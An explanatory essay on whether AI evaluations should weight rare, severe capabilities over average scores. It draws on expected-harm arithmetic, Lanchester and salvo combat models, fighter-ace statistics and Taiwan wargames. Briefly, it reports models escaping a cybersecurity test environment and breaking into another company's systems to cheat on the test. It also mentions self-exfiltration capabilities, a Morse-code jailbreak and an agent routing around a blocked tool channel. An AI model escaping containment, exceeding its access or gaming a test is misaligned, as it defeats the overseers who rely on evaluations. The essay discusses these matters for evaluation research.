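# Should AI evaluations weight rare, high-impact capabilities more heavily than average performance?

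## What does it mean to weight rare capabilities more heavily?

AI evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave. Developers use the results to compare systems and decide whether a new one is fit to release, and regulators use them as evidence of risk. A typical evaluation gives a system a batch of tasks, scores each response and combines the scores into a single number. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that such a number makes it easy to rank systems, but that knowing when and why they fail is often more important. According to *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), almost every safety or quality benchmark for large language models (the systems behind chatbots) reports a mean, such as mean accuracy, mean toxicity or the mean rate of made-up facts.

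An average works well when the tasks matter about equally. But suppose that 99 of 100 tasks cause only minor harm and the other is shutting down a regional power grid. If a system succeeds at the grid task once in twenty attempts, that success barely changes its average, yet it may do more damage than everything else combined. How much extra weight such a capability deserves depends partly on measurement and partly on values.

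### What dangerous-capability evaluations test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as carrying out a network attack. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, gave an early account of the purpose of these tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They defined "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives lost, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political upheaval, such as a war between states. Very few evaluations at the time tested for capabilities that could cause harm on that scale. The paper lists nine capabilities to look for, including a model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, deceive people, help build weapons, and copy itself out of its developer's control.

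In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane and colleagues distinguish tests of *capability*, what a system can do when people ask it and help it, from tests of *propensity*, what it tends to do unprompted. Capability tests depend on *elicitation*, which means getting a system's best performance out of it through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. The paper also calls for testers to search deliberately for cases where a model produces worrying results. This already departs from averaging, because a search for the worst cases doesn't estimate typical performance.

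*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains that more capability never hurts a system's chance of success at a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. It gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so an over-cautious system that takes the $10 and a reckless one that gambles on the $500 both choose badly, even if they can calculate the averages. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation across models between general capability and the tendency to act unsafely, so evaluators can't infer propensity from a general test score.

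Harm may require both a dangerous capability and a propensity to use it. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), evaluators have to assess a system's propensity to use a capability in order to judge how likely that capability is to cause damage. But a malicious user can also do damage with a perfectly obedient system. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed, as a cautious rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. The rule does not account for the probability of misuse or misalignment.

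In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Carter Musheno, 2026), a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, treats the incident as a case of both dangerous capability and misalignment.

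### Scores, severity and expected harm

A system's *success rate* on a task is the share of its repeated attempts that succeed. Its *mean score* on a test is the average result over all tasks and attempts, with equal weight for each. Neither measures consequences, so an evaluator also needs *severity*, which is how much harm an event causes if it occurs, in deaths, dollars or some other agreed unit.

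*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) shows, on a small scale, what an evaluation can miss without this weighting. The study graded attacks on tool-using AI agents by how serious the agent's subsequent actions were. After the researchers put a filter on the agent's tools, the attack success rate, counted as yes or no, fell to zero. Yet one run, 2% of the total, still reached level 4 on the severity scale because the agent found a substitute for the blocked channel.

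*Expected harm* joins severity to probability. For possible events with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and severities s₁, s₂ and so on,

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

A 5% chance of an event of severity 10,000 thus contributes 500 units.

The *tail* is the least likely and most extreme part of a distribution of outcomes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the probability that a response reaches or exceeds a severity threshold. Raising the threshold step by step traces out the tail. The paper tested two fairly mundane failures, responses that run on far too long and responses that get stuck repeating themselves. Both are rare under ordinary prompts, so average-case tests miss them, and both are expensive when they occur. A tail is heavy if it thins so slowly that a few events can make up much of the total harm.

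Tail statistics do not always add useful information. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* tests, with a protocol fixed in advance, whether the shape of the tail helps distinguish four open models on a standard toxicity benchmark. The shape added nothing to what the bulk of the scores already showed. The test covers only one benchmark and one kind of harm, but it is a reason not to assume that every average hides useful information.

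### Rare across attempts, inputs or users

"Rare" can describe three different situations, and a test suited to one of them can miss the others.

A capability can be rare **across attempts**, meaning that a system given the same task repeatedly succeeds only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When each model answered once per request, choosing the most likely word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (two small open models) each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When 10,000 responses to each request were sampled at random, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, a gap of about 10 percentage points that the single-response test did not show. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025)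 distinguishes *accuracy*, the average chance of success on a single attempt, from *capability*, which is whether the model can succeed at all. It sets the threshold for capability at a chance of success somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

A capability may be rare **across tasks or inputs**, when the system succeeds reliably but only on a few tasks or phrasings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. The flaw was discovered only after release, and tests in plain English would not have found it. As Eshra and colleagues stress, the probability of eliciting such a capability depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts, so it changes when the distribution does.

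A mean score cannot distinguish rarity across tasks from rarity across attempts. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks every time and the other four never, for a pass rate of 60%. Another solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts. If it succeeds on 24 of its 40 attempts, its pass rate is also 60%, yet it sometimes solves at least three tasks that the first model never does.

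**Across users.** Most people never try to do serious harm, and most who might want to don't have the means. Musheno pictures a harmful outcome as a gate at the top of a ladder. Each actor starts with some rungs in place (expertise, money, materials, access), and an AI system adds a few more. Those few rungs can be enough for a well-equipped laboratory to reach the gate while leaving a novice far below it.

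The measure here is *uplift*, how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found that the models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work itself. Average results for non-experts are weak evidence about whether AI would help the few users who already have a laboratory.

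Heavy use can make up for a low probability, whatever the source of the rarity. Angell and colleagues take a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. On average it will produce one a day. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, since some days bring several and others none.)

### Two models, three rankings

Take a test of 100 harmful tasks. Ninety-nine have severity 1 and one has severity 10,000.

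| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each of the 99 minor tasks | 60% | 50% |
| Success rate on the severe task | 0% | 5% |
| Mean score | 59.4% | 49.55% |
| Expected harm from one attempt at every task | 59.4 | 549.5 |

Model A's expected harm is 99 × 0.6 = 59.4. Model B's is 549.5, with 99 × 0.5 = 49.5 from the minor tasks and 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 from the severe one. Which model ranks as more dangerous depends on the measure the evaluator chooses.

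By mean score, A ranks as more dangerous. Developers typically train for average-case performance too, and Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that this can leave the probability of rare but very harmful behaviour largely uncontrolled. The mean is more stable, though, because it may draw on thousands of results, while B's 5% could rest on one success in twenty tries.

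*Ranked by expected harm*, B is about nine times as dangerous as A. The severe task accounts for 0.1% of B's mean score but 91% of its expected harm. This method gives the rare capability much more weight without assuming risk aversion, because a unit of harm counts the same whether it occurs alone or with 9,999 others. The extra weight comes from counting a catastrophe as worse than a nuisance. Rarity itself adds no weight, since B's expected harm would rise to 5,049.5 if it managed the severe task half the time.

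*Weighting severe outcomes by more than their expected harm* moves B further ahead. Under expected harm, a 5% chance of losing 10,000 units is as bad as a certain loss of 500. Someone who thinks the gamble is worse wants risk-averse weighting, and needs an argument for it beyond the expected-harm calculation.

Official definitions of risk are compatible with either of the last two positions, because they combine probability and severity without saying that the two must be multiplied. The EU's AI Act defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same words in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' published safety policies, has a criterion that requires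 developers to state the risk they will tolerate as severity multiplied by probability, both in numbers. One policy scored 0% on that criterion.

B's lead over A depends on assumptions that a real evaluator would have to defend, including the severity scale. B overtakes A only if the severe task is more than 198 times as bad as a minor one, and published scales can be far flatter than that. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) assigns weights of one third, two thirds and one to low, medium and high severity. With a weight of one third for the minor tasks and one for the severe task, A scores 19.8 and B scores 16.55, so A still ranks first, as it does under the mean. Severity weighting changes little unless the weights span something like the real range of harm.

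The example also assumes that people attempt every task equally often, but in practice few users may try the severe one. If people attempt it less than about one fiftieth as often as each minor task, A again has the higher expected harm. The example also treats A's 0% as exact, whereas a real test could show only that A had not succeeded so far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating worst-case risks.

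### Why models of conflict bear on the question

AI systems have no long record of catastrophes to check the three rankings against, but military analysts have studied a related problem for much longer and in more detail. They use attrition models, which are sets of equations for how two opposing forces wear each other down. In the simplest models, the analyst enters the average rate at which each side inflicts losses, then calculates which side wins and how much of its force survives. The analyst can then add a rare event that destroys a large part of one side, keep the average loss rate the same, and solve the model again. If the winner changes, the average rate was not enough to predict the outcome.

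## When does a rare capability decide the outcome in models of attrition?

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published his equations of combat during the First World War, with aerial fighting in mind. They describe two forces that shoot at each other until one has no units left. The equations include no randomness, so the same starting numbers always produce the same winner. This makes it easy to check whether a few exceptional units change the outcome beyond their effect on the average.

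### The square law

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets out the version for aimed fire, in which every unit can shoot at any enemy unit. Let R be the number of red units still fighting at time t, and G the number of green units. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones. The numbers r and g measure the units' *effectiveness*. The two forces then shrink at the rates

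dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Red's losses depend on how many green units are shooting, and green's on how many red ones are. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

dG/dR = rR / gG, which rearranges to rR dR = gG dG

Integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

If rR² is larger than gG² at the start, it stays larger throughout the battle, so red's numbers can't reach zero and green loses. MacKay calls rR² and gG² the *fighting strengths* of the two sides. Strength rises in proportion to effectiveness but with the square of numbers, because a larger force both fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more units.

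Suppose green's units are three times as effective as red's, but red has twice as many. Red's strength is 4 against green's 3, so red wins with half its force intact. If green can fight red's force one half at a time, green wins and keeps about 58% of its units.

### A thousand units, ten of them exceptional

Now let green have G₁ units of effectiveness g₁ and G₂ units of effectiveness g₂, with G = G₁ + G₂. MacKay assumes that red's fire falls on the two kinds in proportion to their numbers:

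dR/dt = −(g₁G₁ + g₂G₂)

dG₁/dt = −rR × G₁/G

dG₂/dt = −rR × G₂/G

Both kinds lose the same percentage in any period, so the mix and the average effectiveness, (g₁G₁ + g₂G₂)/G, stay constant. The square law therefore still holds, with this average in place of g.

A force with 990 units of effectiveness 1 and 10 units of effectiveness 100 has a total effectiveness of 990 + 1,000 = 1,990, or an average of 1.99 per unit. Its fighting strength is 1.99 × 1,000² = 1,990,000. A force of N units of effectiveness 1 has strength N², so the mixed force is as strong as about 1,411 such units.

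The ten exceptional units make up 1% of the force and supply half its firepower. But a thousand identical units with the force's average effectiveness, 1.99, would fight exactly the same battle, so the average is enough to predict the winner and the number of survivors.

MacKay rejects counting each exceptional unit as 100 ordinary ones. That would give a total of 1,990 units and a fighting strength of about 3.96 million, twice the correct figure, because the enemy has to destroy only one exceptional unit rather than 100 ordinary units one by one.

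### What breaks the averaging result

The result depends mostly on the assumption of proportional losses. The table shows what the same mixed force is worth if red units of effectiveness 1 target its members in a different order.

| Order in which green's units fall | Worth in ordinary units |
|---|---|
| Exceptional units first | 1,005 |
| Both kinds in proportion | 1,411 |
| Exceptional units last | 1,723 |

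These figures come from applying the equations in two stages. If the exceptional units fall first, R² drops by 29,800 while red destroys them and by another 980,100 while it destroys the other 990. The total drop is 1,009,900, and its square root is about 1,005. If the exceptional units fall last, R² drops by 2,960,100 while red destroys the other 990 and by another 10,000 while it destroys the exceptional units.

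All three battles begin with an average effectiveness of 1.99, but their outcomes differ because the average then changes depending on which units survive. For example, a fighter ace who outlives his squadron contributes more than one would expect from the squadron's initial average.

Opponents also choose their targets. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) cites work by MacKay, and by Lin and MacKay, on the best way to distribute fire against a mixed force. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) describes how MacKay's later equations weight each kind of unit when dividing up the force, so a kind's share need not be proportional to its numbers.

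Effectiveness also matters more when the enemy can't aim. If guns fire at random into an area, fighting strength is proportional to effectiveness times numbers, rather than numbers squared. The mixed force is then worth exactly 1,990 ordinary units, the total that was wrong for aimed fire. Effectiveness still matters only through its average, but a high average makes up for small numbers more easily.

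MacKay describes a similar effect for a few superior units in the middle of a crowd of weaker ones. Under the square law, ten units of effectiveness 600 have a strength of 60,000, and a thousand units of effectiveness 1 have a strength of 1,000,000, so the thousand should win easily. But if the ten find targets easily while the thousand can't all bring their fire to bear, MacKay's equations for this case leave only about 50 of the thousand by the time five of the ten have fallen. The square law then favours the five, by 15,000 to about 2,500. MacKay offers these equations only for the early stages of a battle, and notes that the superior side may still lose eventually.

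### When luck averages out

*On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) adds chance to Lanchester's square law. Units fall one at a time, and the probability that a side loses the next unit equals the other side's share of the total firepower. If 12 units fight 10 of equal quality, the 12 always win under the original equations but win 77% of the time in the random version.

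Whether chance matters depends on the margin between the sides compared with the spread of possible results. For M units against N of equal effectiveness, Kearney and Martin's approximation reduces to

θ = ½(M² − N²) / √((M³ + N³)/3)

The top line is the margin and the bottom line is the spread. The chance that the M units win is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of θ. For 12 against 10, θ is 0.73, which gives the 77%. For 120 against 100, θ is 2.3 and the larger side wins about 99% of the time. The ratio of forces is the same, but hundreds of small, separate accidents mostly cancel out in the larger battle.

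An even fight also becomes less random, relative to its size, as it grows. Lanchester's equations predict that two equal forces wipe each other out, but in the random version one side gets a lucky lead and wins. On average, the winner has about a third of its force left with 100 units a side (33 units), but only about a tenth with 10,000 a side (about 1,050 units).

A rare event that strikes a whole force at once doesn't cancel out in this way. Suppose 1,100 red units face 1,000 green units of the same effectiveness. Red wins with about 458 units left. If green also has a 5% chance of destroying half the red force just before the battle, red's expected loss from that event is 27.5 units. If red lost exactly 27.5 units before every battle, it would still always win, with about 388 left. With the 5% event, green wins one battle in twenty, with about 835 units left. Green would still win one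 in twenty if both forces were a thousand times larger.

Comparing averages can even lead to the wrong choice here. Red averages about 435 survivors when it faces the 5% event, counting its defeats as zero, compared with 388 under the steady loss. A commander who looked only at average survivors would choose the version in which red sometimes loses everything.

How quickly chance matters less as forces grow is partly an assumption of the model. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, list weather, errors of judgement, equipment failures and luck among the factors that Lanchester left out. They assume that random swings in losses grow in proportion to the scale of the engagement, so multiplying both forces by ten multiplies both the expected losses and the swings by ten. Chance then matters as much in a large battle as in a small one. Lucas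 (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, warned that results can depend substantially on where an analyst adds randomness and how much they add.

### Missiles and thresholds

Lanchester's forces wear each other down continuously, but ships armed with missiles can do much of their damage in one exchange. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, treats such a battle as an exchange of *salvos*, in which each side launches a batch of missiles at once. Let A ships attack B ships. Each attacker fires α well-aimed missiles, each defender shoots down z of them, and it takes x hits to put a ship out of action. The number of defending ships put out of action is

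ΔB = (αA − zB) / x

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of B. Hughes assumes that the defence stops every missile until it has used up its capacity, and that every good shot after that hits. The capacity zB is therefore a threshold. Below it the attack achieves nothing, and above it each extra missile does full damage.

Delivering damage all at once also changes how much each side can hurt the other. Hughes considers three aircraft carriers against two, where each carrier's air wing can disable one enemy carrier, which is roughly what he found in the battles of 1942. If both sides strike at the same time, the larger side disables both enemy carriers but loses two of its own. Under continuous fire, it would have lost the equivalent of only 0.76 of a carrier. If the smaller side strikes first, it leaves one enemy carrier, which can no longer win.

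Suppose a defence can stop 20 missiles, and the attacker launches a salvo of 18 with probability 90% and a salvo of 40 with probability 10%. No missiles get through in the first case and 20 get through in the second, so the expected number is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The average salvo is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 40 = 20.2 missiles. Subtracting 20 from that average gives only 0.2, a tenth of the correct figure.

This is a case of *Jensen's inequality*. For any function f that is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, and any random quantity X,

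average of f(X) ≥ f(average of X)

Here X is the size of the salvo and f(X) is the number of missiles that get through, which is zero up to 20 and X − 20 after that. The average is misleading because of the bend at 20. A salvo of 18 falls two short, but this can't cancel any of the 20 hits from a salvo of 40.

The error depends on where the threshold lies. With the same attacker and defences of different sizes, the results are:

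| Missiles the defence can stop | Hits predicted from the average salvo | True expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 |

A defence of 15 cannot completely stop either salvo, so the average gives the right answer. A defence of 45 stops both. The rare salvo counts for more than its share of the average only when the defence is between 18 and 40.

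Jensen's inequality reverses when f bends downwards. If the target has no defence and 20 hits destroy it completely, any further hits are wasted. Calculating from the average salvo gives 20 useful hits, but the true expectation is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 20 = 18.2. The rare large salvo therefore adds less in this case than the average implies.

### A salvo with chance in it

Armstrong (2005), in *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat*, replaced the fixed numbers in Hughes's equation with random ones. Launches can fail, interceptors can miss, and a hit can do more or less damage than expected. His example has six identical ships on each side. On average, each ship fires four good missiles and stops two incoming ones, and two hits put a ship out of action. In Hughes's version, each fleet fires 24 good missiles and stops 12, so 12 get through on each side and disable all six ships.

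In Armstrong's version, a fleet keeps only 0.88 ships on average, but it has a 45% chance of keeping some of its ships and a 1% chance of keeping them all. Each side has a 25% chance of being the only one with ships left, and there is a 21% chance that both keep some. Both fleets lose everything in the remaining 29% of cases, whereas in the fixed version they always do. The average is higher than in the fixed version because of Jensen's inequality. A fleet can't have fewer than zero ships, so the bad cases don't cancel the good ones.

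With a different set of weapons, Armstrong kept one fleet at six ships and varied the size of the other. Hughes's equation predicts that six against six ends in mutual destruction and that seven against six is a certain victory for the larger fleet. With chance included, the probability that the varied fleet wins is 19% at six against six and 67% at seven against six. The versions with and without chance agree when either side has a large advantage.

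Armstrong also proved that more variation helps a fleet that would be wiped out on average and hurts one that would have survivors. A weaker navy should therefore look for rough weather and try unorthodox tactics, and a stronger one should keep the battle predictable. Armstrong and Powell applied the model to a 1942 battle in *A Stochastic Salvo Model Analysis of the Battle of the Coral Sea* (2005) and concluded that the same forces could have produced a wide range of results.

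All this assumes that missiles succeed or fail independently. Armstrong (2011), in *A verification study of the stochastic salvo combat model*, compared the formulas with detailed simulations of 486 scenarios. The formulas were generally very accurate, even for small battles, but less so when missiles tended to succeed or fail together. For example, 48 missiles that each work half the time produce 24 good shots on average. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3.5. If a shared fault means that either all of them work or none do, the average is still 24, but the standard deviation rises to 24.

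*Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) builds such shared variation into its simulations. In a campaign against a well-defended opponent, cheap quadcopters attack armoured vehicles 1,000 times. Their chance of success averages 19% but varies between campaigns, so they may succeed only about 140 times in a bad campaign or about 244 times in a good one. If each attack independently had a 19% chance, four campaigns in five would produce between about 174 and 206 successes. A planner who used the average would order about 2,370 drones to disable 450 vehicles. The paper instead uses 14%, the success rate at the edge of the worst tenth of cases, and arrives at about 3,210. Its inputs are illustrative estimates, drawn largely from open sources on the war in Ukraine.

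### Extreme runs without a rare weapon

In the models discussed so far, the analyst put the rare event in. Lauren (2001), in *Describing Rates of Interaction Between Multiple Autonomous Entities*, found rare outcomes in simulations where neither side had special weapons. He used MANA, a program from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency in which simulated soldiers move around a grid according to simple rules. A small, powerful Blue force had to cross the map through a larger, scattered Red force, similar to the situation US troops faced in Mogadishu in 1993. Red soldiers moved towards Blue when they saw it, gathered with their own side if they were in groups of fewer than three, and attacked only where they outnumbered Blue locally by more than three.

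Lauren kept Blue's firepower at 0.2 and varied Red's from 0.01 to 0.2, with 600 runs at each setting. He compared three cases. In the basic case, Red soldiers reacted only to what they could see. In the second, they could also communicate beyond visual range. The third was a random version of Lanchester's model in which everyone could shoot at everyone else. For each setting, he counted how many runs reached four Blue casualties and measured how quickly they did so.

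At high Red firepower, nearly every run reached four casualties. At low firepower, the number of runs that did so dropped steeply as firepower fell. In one fit, the number was roughly proportional to firepower to the power 1.88, so halving Red's firepower removed nearly three quarters of these runs. Lauren notes that the exponent could lie anywhere between 1 and 2, depending on which points he fitted. In the runs that reached four casualties, Red's firepower affected the speed of the losses less than in the Lanchester case, because Red had gathered in one place, which made up for its weak individual fire.

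Most runs at a given setting ended similarly, but an occasional one had extremely high or unusually low casualties. Lauren calls the distribution fat-tailed, meaning that extreme results are more common than a bell curve would suggest. Which runs went badly depended on where the soldiers happened to gather, so they could not be predicted from the average firepower of a Red soldier. However, this is one invented scenario, and four casualties is a low threshold. The paper also doesn't estimate how heavy the tail of the casualty counts is, so it is better evidence that extreme runs occur than of how often they do.

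### Conditions and omissions

A rare capability can matter beyond its effect on the mean if a threshold lies within the range of possible results, if many successes occur together rather than independently, if the units that have it survive longer than the rest, or if it takes effect before the other side can respond. These conditions matter most when the sides are otherwise close, because if one side is far ahead, a rare success has to be very large to change the winner. The average is enough when effects simply add up, losses fall in proportion, and chances are numerous and independent.

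Attacks on computer networks can meet several of these conditions. One working intrusion may be enough to get past a defence, a flaw in widely used software exposes many targets at once, and an AI system that fails may be able to try again. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* mentions that analysts have applied Lanchester-type equations to network attack and defence. The salvo model is a closer match than those equations for an attack that either gets through or achieves nothing.

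None of these models is a reliable guide to particular battles. In *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations*, Das reviews attempts to fit the equations to campaigns of the Second World War and Korea. One, by Lucas and Turkes, found that none of the classical Lanchester laws consistently fitted the data from Kursk and the Ardennes. Hughes reports that a simple naval model can reproduce a past battle once the analyst knows who fired, when and how accurately. Few of those inputs are available before a battle, and he concludes that no such model has any predictive power.

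The basic equations also leave out surprise, training, retreat and an enemy that changes its methods after the first shock. Hughes's longer version adds multipliers for scouting, readiness and training, but the analyst has to guess their values. All the models measure losses in fighting units and ignore harm to anyone else. The probability of a rare success is usually an input. The 10% chance of a 40-missile salvo and the 5% chance of losing half an army were assumptions, and the equations can't be used to estimate the real probabilities.

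## What do war records and wargames show about rare performers and rare outcomes?

An attrition model takes the probability of a rare success as an input. Analysts can look for that probability in war records and in wargames, which are staged conflicts where people or computer programs make each side's decisions. Both contain many extreme results, but it is often hard to tell whether a result came from unusual ability, luck or the way the organisers set up the game.

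### How good were the aces?

An ace is a fighter pilot with at least five credited victories. In *Theory of aces*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined the victories and casualties of all 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War. The pilots averaged 2.3 victories, but more than half had none. The 392 aces, 13.5% of the pilots, had about 75% of the victories (5,050 of 6,759).

Part of this concentration is automatic, because pilots count as aces only if they have high scores. Luck produces concentration too. If all the pilots had been equally good and each had fought until he lost, the most successful 13.5% would still have won about 42% of the victories.

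The highest score was Manfred von Richthofen's 80. At even odds, the chance of winning 80 fights in a row is 1 in 2⁸⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴, which seems to rule out luck. But German pilots did much better than even odds. They had 6,759 victories and only 810 defeats, where a defeat means that the pilot died or became a prisoner. The share of recorded fights that ended in defeat was therefore

r = 810 / (6,759 + 810) ≈ 0.107

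If every pilot had this chance of losing each fight, the chance that a particular pilot would win 80 in a row is

(1 − 0.107)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.000117

and the chance that at least one of the 2,894 would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.000117)²⁸⁹⁴ ≈ 0.29

Even if Richthofen was no better than other German pilots, there was a 29% chance that one of them would reach a score like his.

The lopsided ratio of victories to defeats has several possible causes. German pilots mostly fought behind their own lines, so those who came down alive landed on their own side and don't count as defeated. Their opponents often flew worse-armed aircraft, and officials sometimes credited more victories than the number of planes lost. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that the cause doesn't matter when comparing German pilots with each other, which is reasonable if it affected them all alike.

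The assumption that every pilot fought until he lost is a bigger problem. More than 800 pilots never won a fight, suffered a wound or lost an aircraft, and many others joined shortly before the war ended. The formula implies about 1,640 aces, four times the real number. If we leave out the 1,133 pilots who had neither a victory nor a defeat, the 29% falls to about 19%. Luck could still explain Richthofen's score, but the calculation doesn't show how skilled he was.

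To estimate skill, Simkin and Roychowdhury looked at how pilots' risk of defeat changed from fight to fight. Pilots lost about 25% of their first recorded fights and 7% of their fifth. After about ten fights, the rate levelled off at around 3%. Either the pilots improved with practice, or the weaker ones died early and the better ones remained.

The paper assumes that only the second process was at work. Each pilot has a fixed defeat rate r, and p(r) describes how these rates vary across all pilots at the start. Among pilots who have won n fights, the distribution of rates is then proportional to

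(1 − r)ⁿ p(r)

Suppose half the pilots lose 30% of their fights and the other half lose 4%. As a group, they lose 17% of their first fights. Those who win ten in a row lose only about 5% of their next fights, although nobody has improved.

Simkin and Roychowdhury searched for the distribution of pilots' defeat rates, p(r), that best fitted the records, preferring smooth distributions to irregular ones. They then estimated from Richthofen's record that his own defeat rate was most likely 2.5%, which puts him in about the top 27% of pilots by skill.

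That is still a large advantage. A pilot with a 2.5% defeat rate can expect 39 victories before his first defeat, compared with about 8 at the average rate of 10.7%. He also has a 13% chance of winning 80 fights in a row. On these figures, a hundred or more German pilots could have reached 80 if they had all kept fighting, but most of them never had enough fights.

Simkin and Roychowdhury leave out learning. They argue that including it would make Richthofen's *innate* ability look even less special, because practice would then explain some of the differences between pilots. But an opponent who met him in 1918 faced his skill at that time, whether innate or learned. Practice could have cut his defeat rate from 10% to 1%, turning an ordinary beginner into an exceptional pilot, and a model that assumes fixed rates could not detect that change.

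AI evaluators face a similar problem when they pick the best result from many systems or attempts. A single extreme score shows that such a score is possible but is weak evidence that the system could repeat it.

### Why the side with the best aces lost

In the Second World War, the Allies regarded any pilot with more than 60 victories as exceptional. German records that became available after the war showed far higher scores, according to Wing Commander Dean Andrew of the Royal Air Force, but Germany still lost the air war.

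MacKay, Strong and Wood (2026), in *The Ace Paradox*, explain this by how the two sides used their best pilots. The Luftwaffe (the German air force) kept its aces in combat, where their number slowly declined. The poorly trained novices who filled the gaps rarely survived long enough to become experts. The Allies routinely moved their aces into training roles, which kept the aces' scores low but improved every new group of pilots. The Luftwaffe's policy of keeping aces in combat was therefore partly responsible for their very high individual scores, but it also wore the force down.

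The paper concludes that aces are "made" rather than "born", the opposite of the assumption in *Theory of aces*. It models a force of novices and experts. Novices who survive can become experts, and they do so more readily when experts leave the front to train them. Moving experts into training weakens the force at first but strengthens it later.

If the rate of transfer is low, the force ends up in what the paper calls the "ace" regime, with no experts and a rapid turnover of novices. If it is higher, the force settles into a "learning" regime, a stable mix of mostly experts with vastly greater fighting strength. The regime changes at a critical transfer rate, known as a *bifurcation* point. For a given transfer rate, the long-run state is globally stable, meaning that the force reaches it whatever mix of pilots it starts with, so even a force that starts with aces will eventually have none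 if it trains too few replacements.

MacKay and colleagues recommend moving experts into training at a substantial fraction of the rate at which they die in combat. A force that loses 20 experts a month would also have to move a good many to its flying schools when it can least spare them.

The model isolates one mechanism, but Germany had other problems, including cuts to aircraft production early in the war and fighting on several fronts. Its defeat therefore doesn't prove that training was decisive, though it does show that a side can have by far the most successful individuals and still lose a long war of attrition.

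The attrition equations in the previous section either fixed exceptional units' share of the force or let that share change only through losses. Replacement matters more in a long war, and it favours the side that can spread a rare skill fastest. Human pilots need months of training to learn such a skill, but a rare skill in an AI system spreads faster because anyone who has the model can run more copies of it.

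### Two wargames about Taiwan

In a typical military wargame, teams of players write orders for each side and umpires decide what happens, sometimes with dice. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) describe this method in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, drawing on the US Naval War College, where they run such games. They insist that wargames are not predictive models and can't produce statistically significant forecasts. Readers often still treat them as forecasts, particularly when the organisers have played a game many times.

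*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes 24 runs of a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. Only three runs used the base case, and the rest changed its assumptions. The number of victories across all 24 therefore depends on how many favourable and unfavourable versions the designers included.

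The games are more useful for showing why an invasion fails. In the later nuclear version, Chinese teams usually landed on the island successfully, but their amphibious fleet then suffered heavy losses. Without a working port or airfield, they were close to defeat by the third to fifth week. In *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, Cancian (2025) recommends that the United States invest in bombers, submarines and long-range anti-ship missiles. Such missiles can have a disproportionate effect for their numbers because the whole invasion depends on a limited fleet of transports. Averaging the performance of each side's weapons would miss that dependence.

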